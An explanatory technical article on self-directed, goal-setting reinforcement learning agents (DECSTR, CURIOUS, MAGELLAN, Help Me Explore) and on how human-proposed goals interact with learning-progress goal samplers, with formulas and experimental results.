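# Human goal injection and mixed-initiative curricula for self-directed learning agents

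## Agents that choose their own goals, and where a person can intervene

An autotelic agent (from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, end) is a learning program that represents, chooses and pursues its own goals and judges for itself whether it has reached them. Such agents come out of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Normally an engineer writes the reward and so decides in advance what the program will learn. An autotelic agent is given no task and builds up skills by practising goals it sets itself. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trace the approach to developmental robotics, which builds machines to model how infants learn, and to its later merger with deep neural networks.

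An agent that chooses its own goals may never learn anything its owner needs if it is left entirely alone. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) called an agent that decided everything without regard for people useless, perhaps even dangerous. They proposed letting people influence which goals the agent pursues, while the agent still makes the choice. Where a person can intervene depends on the agent's internal design.

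### One robot arm and three blocks

*Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) describes DECSTR, an agent that controls a simulated robot arm in front of three coloured blocks. DECSTR senses the positions and velocities of its gripper and the blocks. It also has a coarser description of the scene, made of nine yes-or-no facts. Three give, for each pair of blocks, whether the two are close together, and six give, for each ordered pair, whether the first block is above the second. These facts allow 512 combinations, of which 35 are physically possible, including stacks of two, stacks of three and small pyramids. Each of the 35 is a possible goal, but the agent knows none of them at the start.

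In each round of practice, the agent picks a goal, such as red on green, from its goal repertoire, the set of goals it can currently represent and select. It moves the arm for a short episode and then compares the nine facts with the goal. If the red block has slipped off and lies beside the green one, the attempt has failed. The agent stores the episode and also relabels it as though "red beside green" had been the goal. Then it trains its neural network on a batch of stored experience and starts again. DECSTR needed about 1.24 million episodes to reach a 95% success rate, whereas a person might contribute only a few hundred goals.

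Four pieces of machinery do this work, and each has a short formula.

The goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ while pursuing goal $g$. The agent uses a single network for every goal, so practice at putting red on green can also make it better at putting blue on green.

The goal sampler, $p(g)$, gives the probability that the next episode will have goal $g$. The simplest sampler gives every goal in the repertoire the same chance.

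The success test turns a state and a goal into a reward. With $\varphi(s)$ standing for the nine facts that hold in state $s$, DECSTR's test is

$$R(s, g) = 1 \text{ if } \varphi(s) = g, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

When a goal is a position in space, requiring an exact match would be impractical, so the test uses distance instead. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) counts a block as delivered when it lies within 5 cm of its target. Colas and colleagues include the test in their definition of a goal, which pairs a compact code that names the goal with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. This function is easy to compute in a simulator, where the exact position of every block is available, but much harder to compute on real hardware. Chen, Sima and colleagues, in *Intelligent Robot Manipulation Requires Self-Directed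 Learning*, list evaluation as one of three problems that self-directed robots still have to solve, along with identifying goals and acquiring skills.

Hindsight relabelling addresses a weakness of yes-or-no rewards. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) describes the problem using a reward of 0 when the state satisfies the goal and −1 otherwise. A failed episode yields −1 at every step, so the agent learns almost nothing about which movements were better than others. Relabelling replaces the original goal $g$ with a goal $g'$ that the episode did achieve, in the simplest case $g' = \varphi(s_T)$, the arrangement at the final step $T$. The agent recomputes the rewards under $g'$, and some of them are no longer −1. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues introduced the technique in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), where a robot arm learned to push, slide,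 and pick and place objects from yes-or-no rewards alone, while the same learning algorithm failed without relabelling.

### Learning progress

Uniform sampling wastes effort on goals the agent has mastered and on goals it cannot yet manage. Many autotelic agents therefore weight the sampler by learning progress, the recent change in success on a goal. DECSTR sorts its known goals into five groups by date of discovery, on the theory that easy arrangements turn up early, and keeps the results of its last 1,800 self-tests. Competence $C$ is the success rate over the more recent half of that record. Learning progress is the difference between the two halves:

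$$LP = C_{\text{recent}} - C_{\text{earlier}}.$$

If success on a group of goals rose from 30% to 50%, its $LP$ is 0.2. The chance of drawing a goal from group $i$ is then

$$P_i = \frac{(1 - C_i)\,|LP_i|}{\sum_j (1 - C_j)\,|LP_j|}.$$

The factor $1 - C_i$ shifts practice away from groups the agent has nearly mastered. When success falls, the absolute value sends the agent back to skills it is forgetting.

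Choosing goals by learning progress avoids a problem that Colas and colleagues identify in the simpler rule of favouring goals of intermediate difficulty. If chance events defeat half of all attempts at a goal, the success rate stays near 50% and, under the simpler rule, the agent keeps practising something it cannot improve. Learning progress on that goal is zero, so a sampler based on learning progress drops it. When Akakzia and colleagues replaced DECSTR's sampler with a uniform one, performance fell significantly. *MAGELLAN* (2025), a study of language-model agents, describes learning progress as particularly robust and identifies the remaining difficulty as estimating it when the agent has very many goals, most of which it has rarely tried.

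### Why practice stays near what the agent has already met

DECSTR can select only arrangements it has already experienced. This is typical of the agents that Colas and colleagues surveyed. Whether the repertoire is a list of past outcomes or a neural network trained on them, the sampled goals fall among those the agent has already encountered. Other parts of the loop reinforce this limit. Relabelling teaches the agent only about outcomes it stumbled on, and learning progress can't be measured for a goal outside the repertoire because there is no record of attempts at it.

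With three blocks, an agent working alone can get a long way through random exploration and practice, but five blocks are much harder. *Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) tested a successor of DECSTR on five blocks, which have roughly 70,000 physically possible arrangements. Working alone, the agent never discovered stacks of four or five. Favouring goals with uncertain outcomes worked no better than choosing goals uniformly. Choosing them by learning progress worked better, though that method also used a grouping of goals supplied by the experimenters, and it still failed to cover the space. This is probably because the goals on which an agent improves fastest need not be stepping stones, meaning goals within its reach from which a new goal becomes reachable. The agent reached the tall stacks with the help of a partner, a program with a complete map of the arrangements,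 which suggested goals just beyond those the agent had found.

Even DECSTR, the three-block agent, had help from a simulated helper. After an initial period in which the agent learned alone, the helper began 21% of its episodes with a stack of two blocks already on the table and 9% with a stack of three, and half the time it put a block in the gripper. DECSTR did significantly worse without these head starts. When a paper from this period calls an agent's learning autonomous, the agent may still have had help of this kind.

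Recent robot agents depend less on past experience when choosing goals. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a language model generates candidate tasks in words from the scene, so a task can describe an arrangement that the arm has never produced. A scoring rule then picks the candidate with the highest product of novelty and learnability. Novelty is the average of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ over the combinations of object and skill that a task involves, where $N$ counts earlier attempts at the combination. Learnability is $4r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the average success rate of the skills the task requires. Learnability equals 1 at $r = 0.5$ and drops to 0.36 at $r = 0.9$ or $r = 0.1$, so practice still concentrates on half-learned skills even when the proposed tasks vary widely.

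On a simulated manipulation benchmark, success on unseen tasks rose from 23.2% to 43.8%, but most of that gain came from a better system for planning and checking at test time. With that system held fixed, fifty rounds of self-chosen play added eight or nine percentage points, while fifty rounds of randomly chosen tasks added about two. Zhang and colleagues also note that play is limited to the simulated scenes available and the basic movement commands that engineers supply. There are therefore still reasons to want outside help, even though a language model widens the range of goals an agent can come up with.

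### External, internal, and internal but open to influence

Whether outside help is even possible depends on where an agent's goals come from. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, supply the standard vocabulary. They start from a process that produces items over time, here goals. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for every time $t$, there is a later time $t'$ at which it produces something new by that observer's lights. An open-ended goal-conditioned agent is one that maps its history of observations and actions, plus a goal, to a probability for each action, and that takes its goals from such a process. Three definitions then divide these agents by the origin of the goals:

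- An agent is extrinsic if the process that generates its goals is external to it. An engineer's script that calls for one stack after another produces such an agent.
- An agent is autotelic if its goal generation process is fully internal.
- An agent is teachable if other agents can influence its internal goal generation process. The influence may take the form of demonstrations, descriptions, instructions or feedback.

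An extrinsic agent has no goal sampler $p(g)$ of its own. An autotelic agent has one that depends only on the agent's own history. A teachable agent's sampler also depends on signals from a social partner, which is the person or program that proposes, shows or describes goals.

Taken literally, "fully internal" would mean that an autotelic agent stops being autotelic as soon as someone teaches it. Most authors, including several of the same ones in their 2021 paper, speak of "teachable autotelic agents". This wider usage is the practical one, because the agent still chooses its goals even when a partner affects which goals it can choose from or how it chooses. Strict open-endedness also requires an endless supply of distinct goals, which a table with 35 arrangements cannot provide. The distinction based on where goals come from still holds without that requirement.

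Language models make it harder to say which goals are "internal". The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) proposes its own task when the user gives none, but only because its instructions tell it to. When the user does give a task, the agent may refine, modify or replace it, so it is teachable only in a loose sense. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), the agent, Eko, receives no prompt to generate tasks or to play, and the experimenters observe whether it does so anyway.

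In 2021, Sigaud and colleagues compared the three kinds of agent to three ways that children learn. Direct instruction, in which a tutor sets a child's goals step by step, corresponds to an agent that takes its goals from outside. Free play corresponds to the autotelic agent. Assisted discovery, or guided play, falls between the two. The tutor intervenes in the child's own exploration to make it more fruitful, and in the education research they cite, this works better than either direct instruction or free play. The tutor aims for what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, the range between what a learner can do alone and what the learner can do with help. The zone moves as the learner improves, so good help keeps changing and eventually stops. The parallel has given engineers useful ideas about when to intervene, but it is weak evidence that a robot arm will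 benefit, because children bring to a lesson a great deal that these agents lack, such as an understanding of what the tutor is trying to convey.

### Five places where a person can act

Sigaud and colleagues named two ways to influence an autotelic agent, through its goal representations and through its goal sampling. The loop described above allows a finer division into five ways.

- The way the agent represents goals. DECSTR's nine facts cover closeness and height, so "turn the red block a quarter of the way round" cannot be a goal for it however long it practises. Someone who adds a fact about rotation creates a whole family of goals at once. Descriptions in ordinary words can do similar work: an agent called IMAGINE turns a simulated partner's remarks about what it has just done into goals it can pursue later.
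- The repertoire. A person can insert a stack of three before the agent has ever produced one. A goal that enters in this way is an added goal.
- The sampling weights. A person can leave the repertoire as it is and make pyramids come up more often. Weights matter for added goals too, since a goal that the sampler almost never draws changes almost nothing.
- The success test. Tightening the tolerance from 5 cm to 1 cm leaves the name of the goal alone and changes what the agent has to learn. A person can also supply the examples from which an agent learns to recognise success, as the simulated partner does for IMAGINE.
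- The route to a goal. A person can show the movements, arrange an easier starting scene, or suggest an intermediate goal. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, demonstrations solved a pick-and-place task on which hindsight relabelling alone always failed, though the agent had the goal and the test from the beginning.

A program can also intervene at any of these places, instead of a person. In the block-stacking experiments of *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026), a language model generates the goals and their order, and the agent learns to lift the red block before it learns to put red on green. One action by a person can also affect several of these places. The instruction "put red on green" may add a goal, raise its weight and trigger an immediate attempt. Some current systems deliberately separate these effects.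 *AIvilization v0* (2026), a simulated society of language-model agents, lets its users set long-term goals that shape an agent's planning over many cycles. Users can also issue short commands, such as an order to buy something, that take effect immediately and influence later behaviour through the agent's memory.

### Extending and redirecting

A person's goals can extend what an agent is able to do or redirect its effort. Extending makes more goals reachable, while redirecting changes which reachable goals the agent works on. A suggestion extends the five-block agent's abilities if it leads the agent to a stack of four that it would never have found by itself. Getting the same agent to practise pyramids instead of pairs, when it could already build both, only redirects it.

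To tell whether a partner's help extended the range of goals an agent can reach or redirected its practice, researchers can train a second copy of the agent for the same number of episodes without a partner, then test both on the same goals. Goals that only the helped agent can reach are evidence of extension. If both agents reach the same goals but differ in how often they practised them or how soon they became good at them, the help redirected the agent's practice.

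Whether a partner extends an agent's range or redirects the agent within it can depend on what "reachable" means. Working alone, Akakzia and colleagues' five-block agent sometimes built two separate stacks of two, but it could not do so reliably until the partner began making proposals. If one lucky success makes a goal reachable, the partner redirected the agent within its existing range, but if reaching a goal requires regular success, the partner extended that range. Regular success is the more useful standard for anyone who wants the robot to build the stacks on request.

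How much a person can extend what an agent learns also depends on the size of the world. DECSTR, with its head starts, masters all 35 arrangements of three blocks by the end of training. A person who adds one of those goals can change when the agent learns it, but not how many arrangements it eventually masters.

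## What the agent's goal sampler does with an added goal

Depending on its goal sampler, an agent can practise an added goal in anything from nearly half of all episodes to almost none. If a person adds the goal of stacking four blocks to a robot arm's goals, for example, how often the arm practises it depends on whether the sampler treats all goals alike, reserves a fixed share of practice for human goals, or chooses goals by learning progress.

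### Uniform sampling

If the repertoire holds $n$ goals of the agent's own and a person adds $k$ more, a uniform sampler gives the added goals a combined share of

$$\frac{k}{n+k}.$$

Ten added goals among 1,000 get about 1% of the practice. Among 70,000 goals, roughly the number of physically possible arrangements of five blocks, they get about 0.014%. Over 1.24 million episodes, the number DECSTR needed for three blocks, that is 177 episodes, or about 18 per goal.

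This assumes that the agent knows all 70,000 goals from the start. In practice the repertoire grows. The five-block agent of Akakzia and colleagues draws uniformly from the arrangements it has discovered so far, so a goal that enters early has few competitors. As an illustration, let the repertoire grow at a steady rate from nothing to $n$ goals over $T$ episodes, with the $k$ added goals present throughout. Their total practice is then about

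$$\frac{kT}{n}\ln\left(1+\frac{n}{k}\right)$$

episodes, or roughly 1,570 with the numbers above. But half of those episodes fall within the first 1.2% of training, when the agent can hardly control a single block. An early proposal gets more attempts, and many of them come too soon to be much use except as material for hindsight relabelling.

### Reserving a share for human goals

A simple remedy for dilution is to set aside a fraction $e$ of all episodes for goals that people propose:

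$$p(g) = (1-e)\,p_{\text{agent}}(g) + e\,p_{\text{human}}(g).$$

Here $p_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's usual sampler and $p_{\text{human}}$ spreads the reserved episodes over the human goals. With $e = 0.05$ and 1.24 million episodes, ten human goals share 62,000 episodes, or 6,200 each, whether the agent has 1,000 other goals or 70,000. Each human goal's share shrinks only if the person adds more goals, so a hundred would get 620 episodes each. Akakzia and colleagues' partner works on this principle, since the experimenters fix the proportion of social episodes in advance.

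However, an agent can fail to learn a goal even when that goal is guaranteed a share of practice. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, trained agents in Craftax, a survival and crafting game, on 256 goals written in words. In one set of experiments, they made a single goal the target and used the other 255 for supporting practice. Each round of training had 64 goal slots, four of which always went to the target. With this 6.25% share, agents practised the target for at least 94 million of about 1.5 billion game steps.

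When a learning-progress sampler filled the other 60 places, the agent ended with a success rate of 2% at reaching the game's first underground level, and 0% at both collecting 64 pieces of wood and placing a furnace. It did learn the fourth target, defeating a skeleton. When the target filled every place, the agent had zero success on all four targets. The agent probably failed because it earned a reward only when it achieved its assigned goal. To place a furnace, it must first obtain a wooden pickaxe, and if it never happens to complete the whole sequence, further attempts teach it nothing. Hindsight relabelling would help only with outcomes that the agent happens to reach.

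The learning-progress sampler was at some disadvantage because it gave weight only to progress on the target, so it chose the supporting goals at random while the agent made no progress on the target. But when Pappalardo and colleagues moved half of the weight to the other goals, the agent still never collected 64 pieces of wood or placed a furnace, and it did worse at reaching the underground level.

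### Sampling by learning progress

The standard form of learning-progress sampling comes from Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*. With $N$ goals in the repertoire, goal $i$ comes up with probability

$$p_i = (1-h)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|} + \frac{h}{N}.$$

The agent picks a fraction $h$ of its goals uniformly at random, so that it occasionally checks those with no recent progress. CURIOUS set $h$ to 0.4. It used the formula to choose among four kinds of goal (reaching, pushing, picking and placing, and stacking), then chose a target position at random within that kind. DECSTR's formula also multiplies progress by $1 - C$, but it behaves much the same way with an added goal.

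In this example with invented numbers, $h = 0.2$ and the agent has two goals of its own, A with progress 0.30 and B with progress 0.10. A person adds a third goal that is too hard at first, later becomes learnable, and is finally mastered. Progress on A and B stays the same throughout.

| Added goal | Its progress | Its share | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too hard | 0 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
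| Learnable | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Mastered | 0 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

In the middle row, the calculation is $0.8 \times 0.30/0.70 + 0.2/3 \approx 0.41$. In the other two rows, the first term is zero, so the added goal gets only its part of the random share, $0.2/3 \approx 0.07$.

The formula treats a goal that is out of reach the same as one the agent has mastered. If a person proposes the stack of four a hundred times while it is out of reach, the repertoire lists it once, its progress stays at zero, and the agent practises it no more than before. A single proposal when the stack becomes learnable gets six times as much practice, so the timing of a proposal can matter more than the number of proposals. After mastering the stack, the agent practises it less until it starts to forget how to build it. This suits a person who wants the agent to acquire the skill, but not one who wants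 it to keep building stacks.

The same pattern appeared in a training run of CURIOUS. The agent had solved reaching by about 10,000 episodes, but its progress on picking and placing and on stacking stayed small until about 35,000. If someone had asked for stacks at episode 5,000, stacking would have received little more than its part of the 10% of episodes chosen at random for the next 30,000 episodes. Across five runs, reaching always came first and pushing second, but the order of the other two varied. A few chance successes on one of them raised its measured progress, which led to more practice and then more successes. A person who could produce those first successes might well change the order, although Colas and colleagues didn't test this.

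Neglecting goals that show no progress helps when people propose goals the agent can never reach. Colas and colleagues gave their agent four achievable kinds of goal and zero, four or seven impossible kinds, which involved pushing cubes beyond the arm's reach. With seven impossible kinds, a uniform sampler wastes 7/11 (64%) of its practice. The advantage of learning-progress sampling over uniform sampling grew as they added impossible kinds.

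The drawback appears when the repertoire is large. A goal without progress is sampled with probability $h/N$, which with $h = 0.2$ is a fifth of what uniform sampling would give it. Among 1,000 goals that is one attempt every 5,000 episodes, so a goal could become learnable long before the agent had tried it often enough to detect the change. Colas and colleagues acknowledged that their estimate, a moving average of test results, was slow to react to newly learnable goals even with only a few kinds to track. Reserving a small share of episodes for human goals would help by giving the agent enough attempts to measure progress. If ten human goals split a share of $e = 0.05$, each would get an attempt about every 200 episodes.

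### Predicting progress on goals the agent has not tried

Another way to avoid the problem is to estimate progress without waiting for a record of attempts. *MAGELLAN*, by Loris Gaven and colleagues, does this for an agent built on Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters. The agent reads a description of a scene, chooses actions and learns from success or failure.

The agent's world, Little-Zoo, is entirely text. To grow a lion, the agent has to water a seed, feed the grown plant to a baby herbivore and feed the grown herbivore to the baby lion, which takes at least ten actions. A goal is an instruction combined with the objects in the scene, so "grow lion" in a scene without water is a separate goal, and an impossible one. There are about 20 million combinations. Gaven and colleagues drew sets of 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 goals, in which 80% were impossible, 16% involved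 grasping an object, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore. They reduced the impossible share from 92% in the full space, partly because random sampling would otherwise have taken too long to reach anything learnable.

MAGELLAN first predicts success and then derives progress from it, as follows.

1. A separately trained version of the language model reads the goal and the scene. A small network attached to it converts the model's internal representation into a probability of success, $C(g)$.
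2. The predictor trains on the agent's 5,000 most recent pairs of goal and outcome. Training also changes the language model's representation, so that similar goals move closer together. A success at growing carrots can then raise the predicted success at growing tomatoes, even if the agent has never tried tomatoes.
3. The method saves the last 100 versions of the predictor. Progress on a goal is the difference between what the newest and the oldest saved versions predict for it:

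$$|LP(g)| = |C_{\text{new}}(g) - C_{\text{old}}(g)|.$$

4. The agent samples goals in proportion to this value, with a random share that falls from 100% at the start to 20%.

Step 3 gives every goal a progress value, including goals the agent has never attempted. Step 2 depends on the language model's representation being able to change. When Gaven and colleagues froze it, the agent got no further than growing plants.

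The MAGELLAN paper compares its method with four other ways of estimating progress. One stops training at intervals and tests the agent on every goal, which is accurate but takes so much computation that the researchers could only estimate the amount. Another tests samples from expert-defined groups of similar goals. The last two need less computation because they rely on the results of ordinary practice. One of these keeps a separate record for each goal, and the other pools results within the expert's groups. The expert put all the impossible goals in one group, which greatly helps the methods that use the groups. The training comparison also included uniform sampling.

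In a first experiment, with 50,000 episodes for each of three goal-set sizes, MAGELLAN estimated the agent's competence about as accurately as the testing methods, without needing test episodes. The main experiment trained agents on 25,000 goals for 500,000 episodes, with eight runs per method. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success in all four families of achievable goals. Agents that kept a separate record for each goal never mastered growing carnivores, probably because they had too few attempts per goal. They averaged only 20, while each record holds 100 results and compares the older half with the newer half. Agents that pooled results within expert groups learned faster than those using MAGELLAN, because their random choices were made among groups and so landed on impossible goals much less often.

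Gaven and colleagues then checked the predictions on goals that the agent had never seen. MAGELLAN's predicted success rate was off by an average of 0.11 across the four families, against 0.09 with expert groups and 0.53 with separate records, where the prediction for a new goal is always zero. MAGELLAN's error was largest for carnivores, at 0.30, because it overestimated how well the agent's skill would carry over to new carnivores.

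### Changing the goals during training

In the experiment closest to a person adding goals, Gaven and colleagues took one agent trained with MAGELLAN and, at ten points 50,000 episodes apart, replaced all its goals with unseen ones from the same families. From each point, they continued training for 50,000 episodes with MAGELLAN, separate records, expert groups or uniform sampling, again with eight runs each.

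The results depended on what the agent was learning at each swap. At the first swap, it had mastered grasping and growing plants and was making no progress on anything else. MAGELLAN had no progress to carry over to the new goals, and the expert groups found the next learnable family sooner than MAGELLAN did. At the next three swaps, the agent was learning to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN identified the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones and continued practising them, matching the expert groups and outperforming the other two methods. At the later swaps, the agent had learned almost everything. Success then fell under separate records and uniform sampling and did not recover within 50,000 episodes, while it stayed high under MAGELLAN and the expert groups.

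This implies that a good predictor can remove much of the delay for a newly added goal. A goal that resembles something the agent is currently learning can get a large share of practice from its first episode, while one that resembles nothing the agent is making progress on has to wait for the random share, as in the first swap. But if an added goal merely looks like goals the agent mastered long ago, both versions of the predictor may give it a high chance of success. Its estimated progress would then be close to zero, and the agent would neglect a goal it can't achieve. The error on carnivores makes this plausible, but Gaven and colleagues didn't test for it.

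A program, not a person, generated these goals from the same four families as the originals, and they replaced the old goals rather than being added to them. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can quickly place unfamiliar goals in its curriculum. It doesn't show how an agent would handle ten human goals added to 25,000 others, particularly if the ten were of a kind it had never encountered.

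### Work since MAGELLAN

Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) used MAGELLAN in *HERAKLES* as the goal sampler for an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 17 goals supplied from outside. Every agent they compared used the same sampler, so their results don't show whether it was a good choice. Their agent does have a useful safeguard in how it selects subgoals. A language model breaks each goal into subgoals, which it picks from a menu of those that a low-level controller can probably carry out. Every subgoal has a minimum probability of appearing on the menu, because otherwise one with a low predicted success rate would never be practiced and its rate could never rise. Unlike $h/N$, this minimum applies to each subgoal separately and doesn't shrink as goals accumulate, though the language model still has to pick the subgoal from the menu.

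Carta and colleagues also found that some new goals need no practice. Their agent collected one piece of wood, a goal it had trained on, in 92% of attempts, and four pieces, a goal it had not trained on, in 91%. It made a wooden sword, also a new goal, in 40% of attempts, compared with 47% for the wooden pickaxe it had practised making. When an added goal only repeats or slightly varies a known skill, how often the sampler picks it may hardly matter.

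Pappalardo and colleagues dealt directly with goals on which the agent has had no success. As they point out, past progress provides no basis for ranking such goals, even when some are within reach and others are not. Before training, they gave a language model descriptions of the game, the goals and the learner, and asked it two questions. One was which goals the agent should be competent at before direct practice on a given goal would pay off. From the answers they computed a readiness score for each goal $m$ that the agent could not yet achieve:

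$$f(m) = E_0(m) + \sum_s E(s,m)\,P(s).$$

$P(s)$ is the agent's current success rate on goal $s$, and $E(s,m)$ is the weight the language model gives to competence at $s$ as a sign of readiness for $m$. $E_0(m)$ is the weight for goals a beginner could start at once, and all the weights for a given $m$ add up to 1. If the model gives equal weight to two signs of readiness, and the agent succeeds at them 80% and 40% of the time, the score is 0.6. In one run, learning to collect 32 pieces of wood raised the sampling share of the 64-piece target while the agent's success rate on that target was still zero, a change that a sampler relying on progress alone could not have made.

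The other question was which goals would help the agent learn other goals. The sampler used the answers to give extra weight to progress on goals that led towards the target. With both additions, final success rose from 2% to 44% for reaching the underground level, from 0% to 17% for collecting 64 pieces of wood, and from 0% to 79% for placing a furnace. The agent learned to defeat a skeleton faster, but its final success rate on that goal was similar.

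Most of the gain came from the extra weight on helpful goals. Without it, no method finished with any success on the wood or furnace targets. Redirecting practice among the other goals therefore extended what the agent could reach, which practising the target alone did not do. Each average covers only five runs, and the runs differed widely. Pappalardo and colleagues also dropped two targets on which no method had succeeded in a trial run, so results on a typical difficult goal may be worse than these figures suggest.

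The help mattered much less when there was no particular target and all 256 goals were weighted equally. The standard learner improved somewhat faster at first but eventually reached the same level as with ordinary learning-progress sampling. A learner that could use its skills at other goals as subroutines stayed ahead, averaging 31.3% success compared with 25.5%.

Developers of language models now face a similar choice when they decide which problems a model should train on. *DéjàQ* (2026) favours problems that the model can solve sometimes but not consistently. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes a growing family of methods that predict which prompts will be informative and sample those more often, and it warns that the most productive prompts for training may not be the ones closest to what the developer wants the model to do. The same problem arises when a person adds a goal to an agent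 that samples goals by learning progress. The goal's share of samples depends on how fast the agent is improving at it, and how much the person wants it has no effect unless someone reserves a share for the goal or gives it a weight.

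## Proposing goals just beyond what the agent can do

An agent that samples goals by learning progress rarely practises a goal it cannot yet reach, and it soon neglects one it has mastered. Someone who can propose only a few goals should therefore choose ones between these two extremes. *Help Me Explore*, by Akakzia and colleagues, is the most direct test of how few such proposals an agent needs. Its protocol, also called Help Me Explore, sets when a social partner steps in and what it proposes. The 2022 experiments used GANGSTR, the successor of DECSTR that works with five blocks, and a program acted as the partner throughout.

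### A social episode

At first GANGSTR practises alone. It moves the arm at random and adds every arrangement it produces to its repertoire. Once the agent knows some easy goals, the partner takes over a fixed proportion of the episodes. The partner has a map on which each arrangement is a point, and a line joins two arrangements if moving a single block turns one into the other. It also has a list of everything the agent has produced. It compares the map with the list to find arrangements the agent knows that are next to one it doesn't.

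Suppose the agent has built a stack of three but never a stack of four. A social episode then runs as follows.

1. The partner proposes the stack of three. This is a frontier goal, a known arrangement that borders on an unknown one.
2. The agent tries to build it. If it fails, the partner proposes nothing more in that episode.
3. If the agent succeeds, the partner immediately proposes the stack of four. This is a beyond goal, an arrangement next to the frontier goal that the agent has never produced. The agent starts on it with the stack of three still standing.
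4. If the agent fails at the beyond goal, it stores the pair of goals and can rehearse them later without the partner.

The partner helps by getting the agent to the right starting point, without ever demonstrating a movement or touching the blocks. Random movements are very unlikely to produce a stack of four from blocks lying on the table, but much more likely to do so from a finished stack of three.

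According to *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), the most efficient curricula sample goals at the frontier of what the agent has already achieved. However, a goal can lie on that frontier and still yield no learning progress, for example when the agent already builds a stack of three blocks every time it tries.

The partner has only a rough model of what the agent can do, because one lucky success is enough to put an arrangement on the list. The agent may not know how to reach such an arrangement again, as Akakzia (2022) points out in *Teaching Predicate-based Autotelic Agents*, a doctoral thesis that includes a revised version of the study. In the thesis's best-performing condition, the partner made only one beyond proposal for every four frontier proposals, which suggests that many social episodes ended at the first goal.

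Communication was also easier than it would be with a person. The partner gave the agent each goal in the agent's own encoding, a complete list of which blocks are close together and which are above which. A person would find it tedious to fill in such a list for five blocks. Akakzia suggests letting people use ordinary language or state only some of the facts, since some facts follow from others (two stacked blocks must be close together).

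### How GANGSTR finds its way back to a frontier goal

GANGSTR describes a scene with the same kinds of yes-or-no facts as DECSTR. Five blocks make ten pairs with three facts each, so there are 30 facts and $2^{30}$ (about a billion) combinations. Roughly 70,000 of these are physically possible. Every episode starts with all five blocks on the table, without the ready-made stacks that helped DECSTR.

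To reach a distant goal, GANGSTR breaks it into sub-goals. It keeps a map of its own, similar in form to the partner's but empty at the start, and adds arrangements and moves as it encounters them. Each move has an estimated success rate $s$, which begins at 0.5. After every attempt, the agent updates it:

$$s \leftarrow 0.99\,s + 0.01\,o,$$

where $o$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. At this pace it takes 69 successes in a row to lift an estimate from 0.5 to 0.75. The map can grow to more than 500,000 moves, so most of them would never collect enough attempts for a useful estimate.

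Akakzia and colleagues dealt with this by having the agent record only moves that change the position of a single block, and pool results across all 120 ways of relabelling the five blocks. A success at putting red on green therefore also counts towards putting blue on yellow.

The estimated success rate of a route is the product of the success rates of its moves. A route of two moves at 0.9 each has a rate of 0.81, so it is safer than a single move at 0.6. During training, the agent alternates between the safest route and one chosen from the five shortest, because it needs to try short routes to find out how reliable they are. In tests, it always takes the safest route.

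### More proposals, up to a point

Akakzia and colleagues trained agents with different proportions of social episodes, using five runs for each proportion. They tested the agents on 11 classes of arrangement that a person could easily describe, such as a stack of four, or a small pyramid beside a stack of two. Each test used 24 goals from every class, 264 in all, and an attempt succeeded only if the final arrangement matched the goal. The overall score is the average success rate across the classes.

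The table gives the main results. The middle column converts each proportion into episodes, using the paper's training settings. An epoch, the stretch of training between two tests, has 50 cycles. In each cycle, 24 parallel copies of the simulation perform 10 episodes each, which makes 12,000 episodes per epoch.

| Social episodes | Number per epoch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Never discovers stacks of four or five |
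| 0.1% | 12 | Begins to learn the difficult classes |
| 0.2% | 24 | Discovers every class and reaches the top level of success |
| 5% | 600 | Learns faster than at 100% |
| 20% | 2,400 | Learns every class quickly |
| 100% | 12,000 | Beats the lone agent but learns more slowly than at 5% or 20% |

All the agents with a partner outperformed the lone agent by more than 30%. The difference was statistically significant even at 0.1%. An agent that always followed proposals did worse than one that also practised alone, probably because it had too little time to consolidate what it had found.

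For stacks of four and five, the order of events during training is good evidence that the proposals caused the improvement. The partner began to propose the stack, then the agent started to produce it, and its success rate rose only later. For a pyramid beside a stack of two, the agent had already found the arrangement by chance on its own, but its success rate rose sharply only when the proposals began.

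In the 20% condition, the partner ran out of proposals after about 30% of training. This happens when no known arrangement borders an unknown one, which means the agent has encountered every arrangement on the partner's map at least once. The agent trained alone for the remaining 70%, so the partner took part in about 6% of episodes overall.

The paper concludes that 0.2% was enough for the agent to master all possible arrangements, but the tests cover too few arrangements to show this. Each of the 11 classes contains at most 120 arrangements, so together they cover at most 1,320, under 2% of the 70,000. They include the tall stacks, which are presumably among the hardest, but the agent could still have struggled with untested combinations, such as a stack of two beside another pair of blocks placed close together.

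### How many proposals a person would have to make

Twenty-four social episodes per epoch add up over a full training run. The thesis equates 0.5% of training with 1,200 episodes, which implies a total of 240,000, or 20 epochs of 12,000. If the runs in the original paper were about as long, 0.2% would be 480 social episodes and 0.1% would be 240. At a minute per episode, 480 would take a person eight hours.

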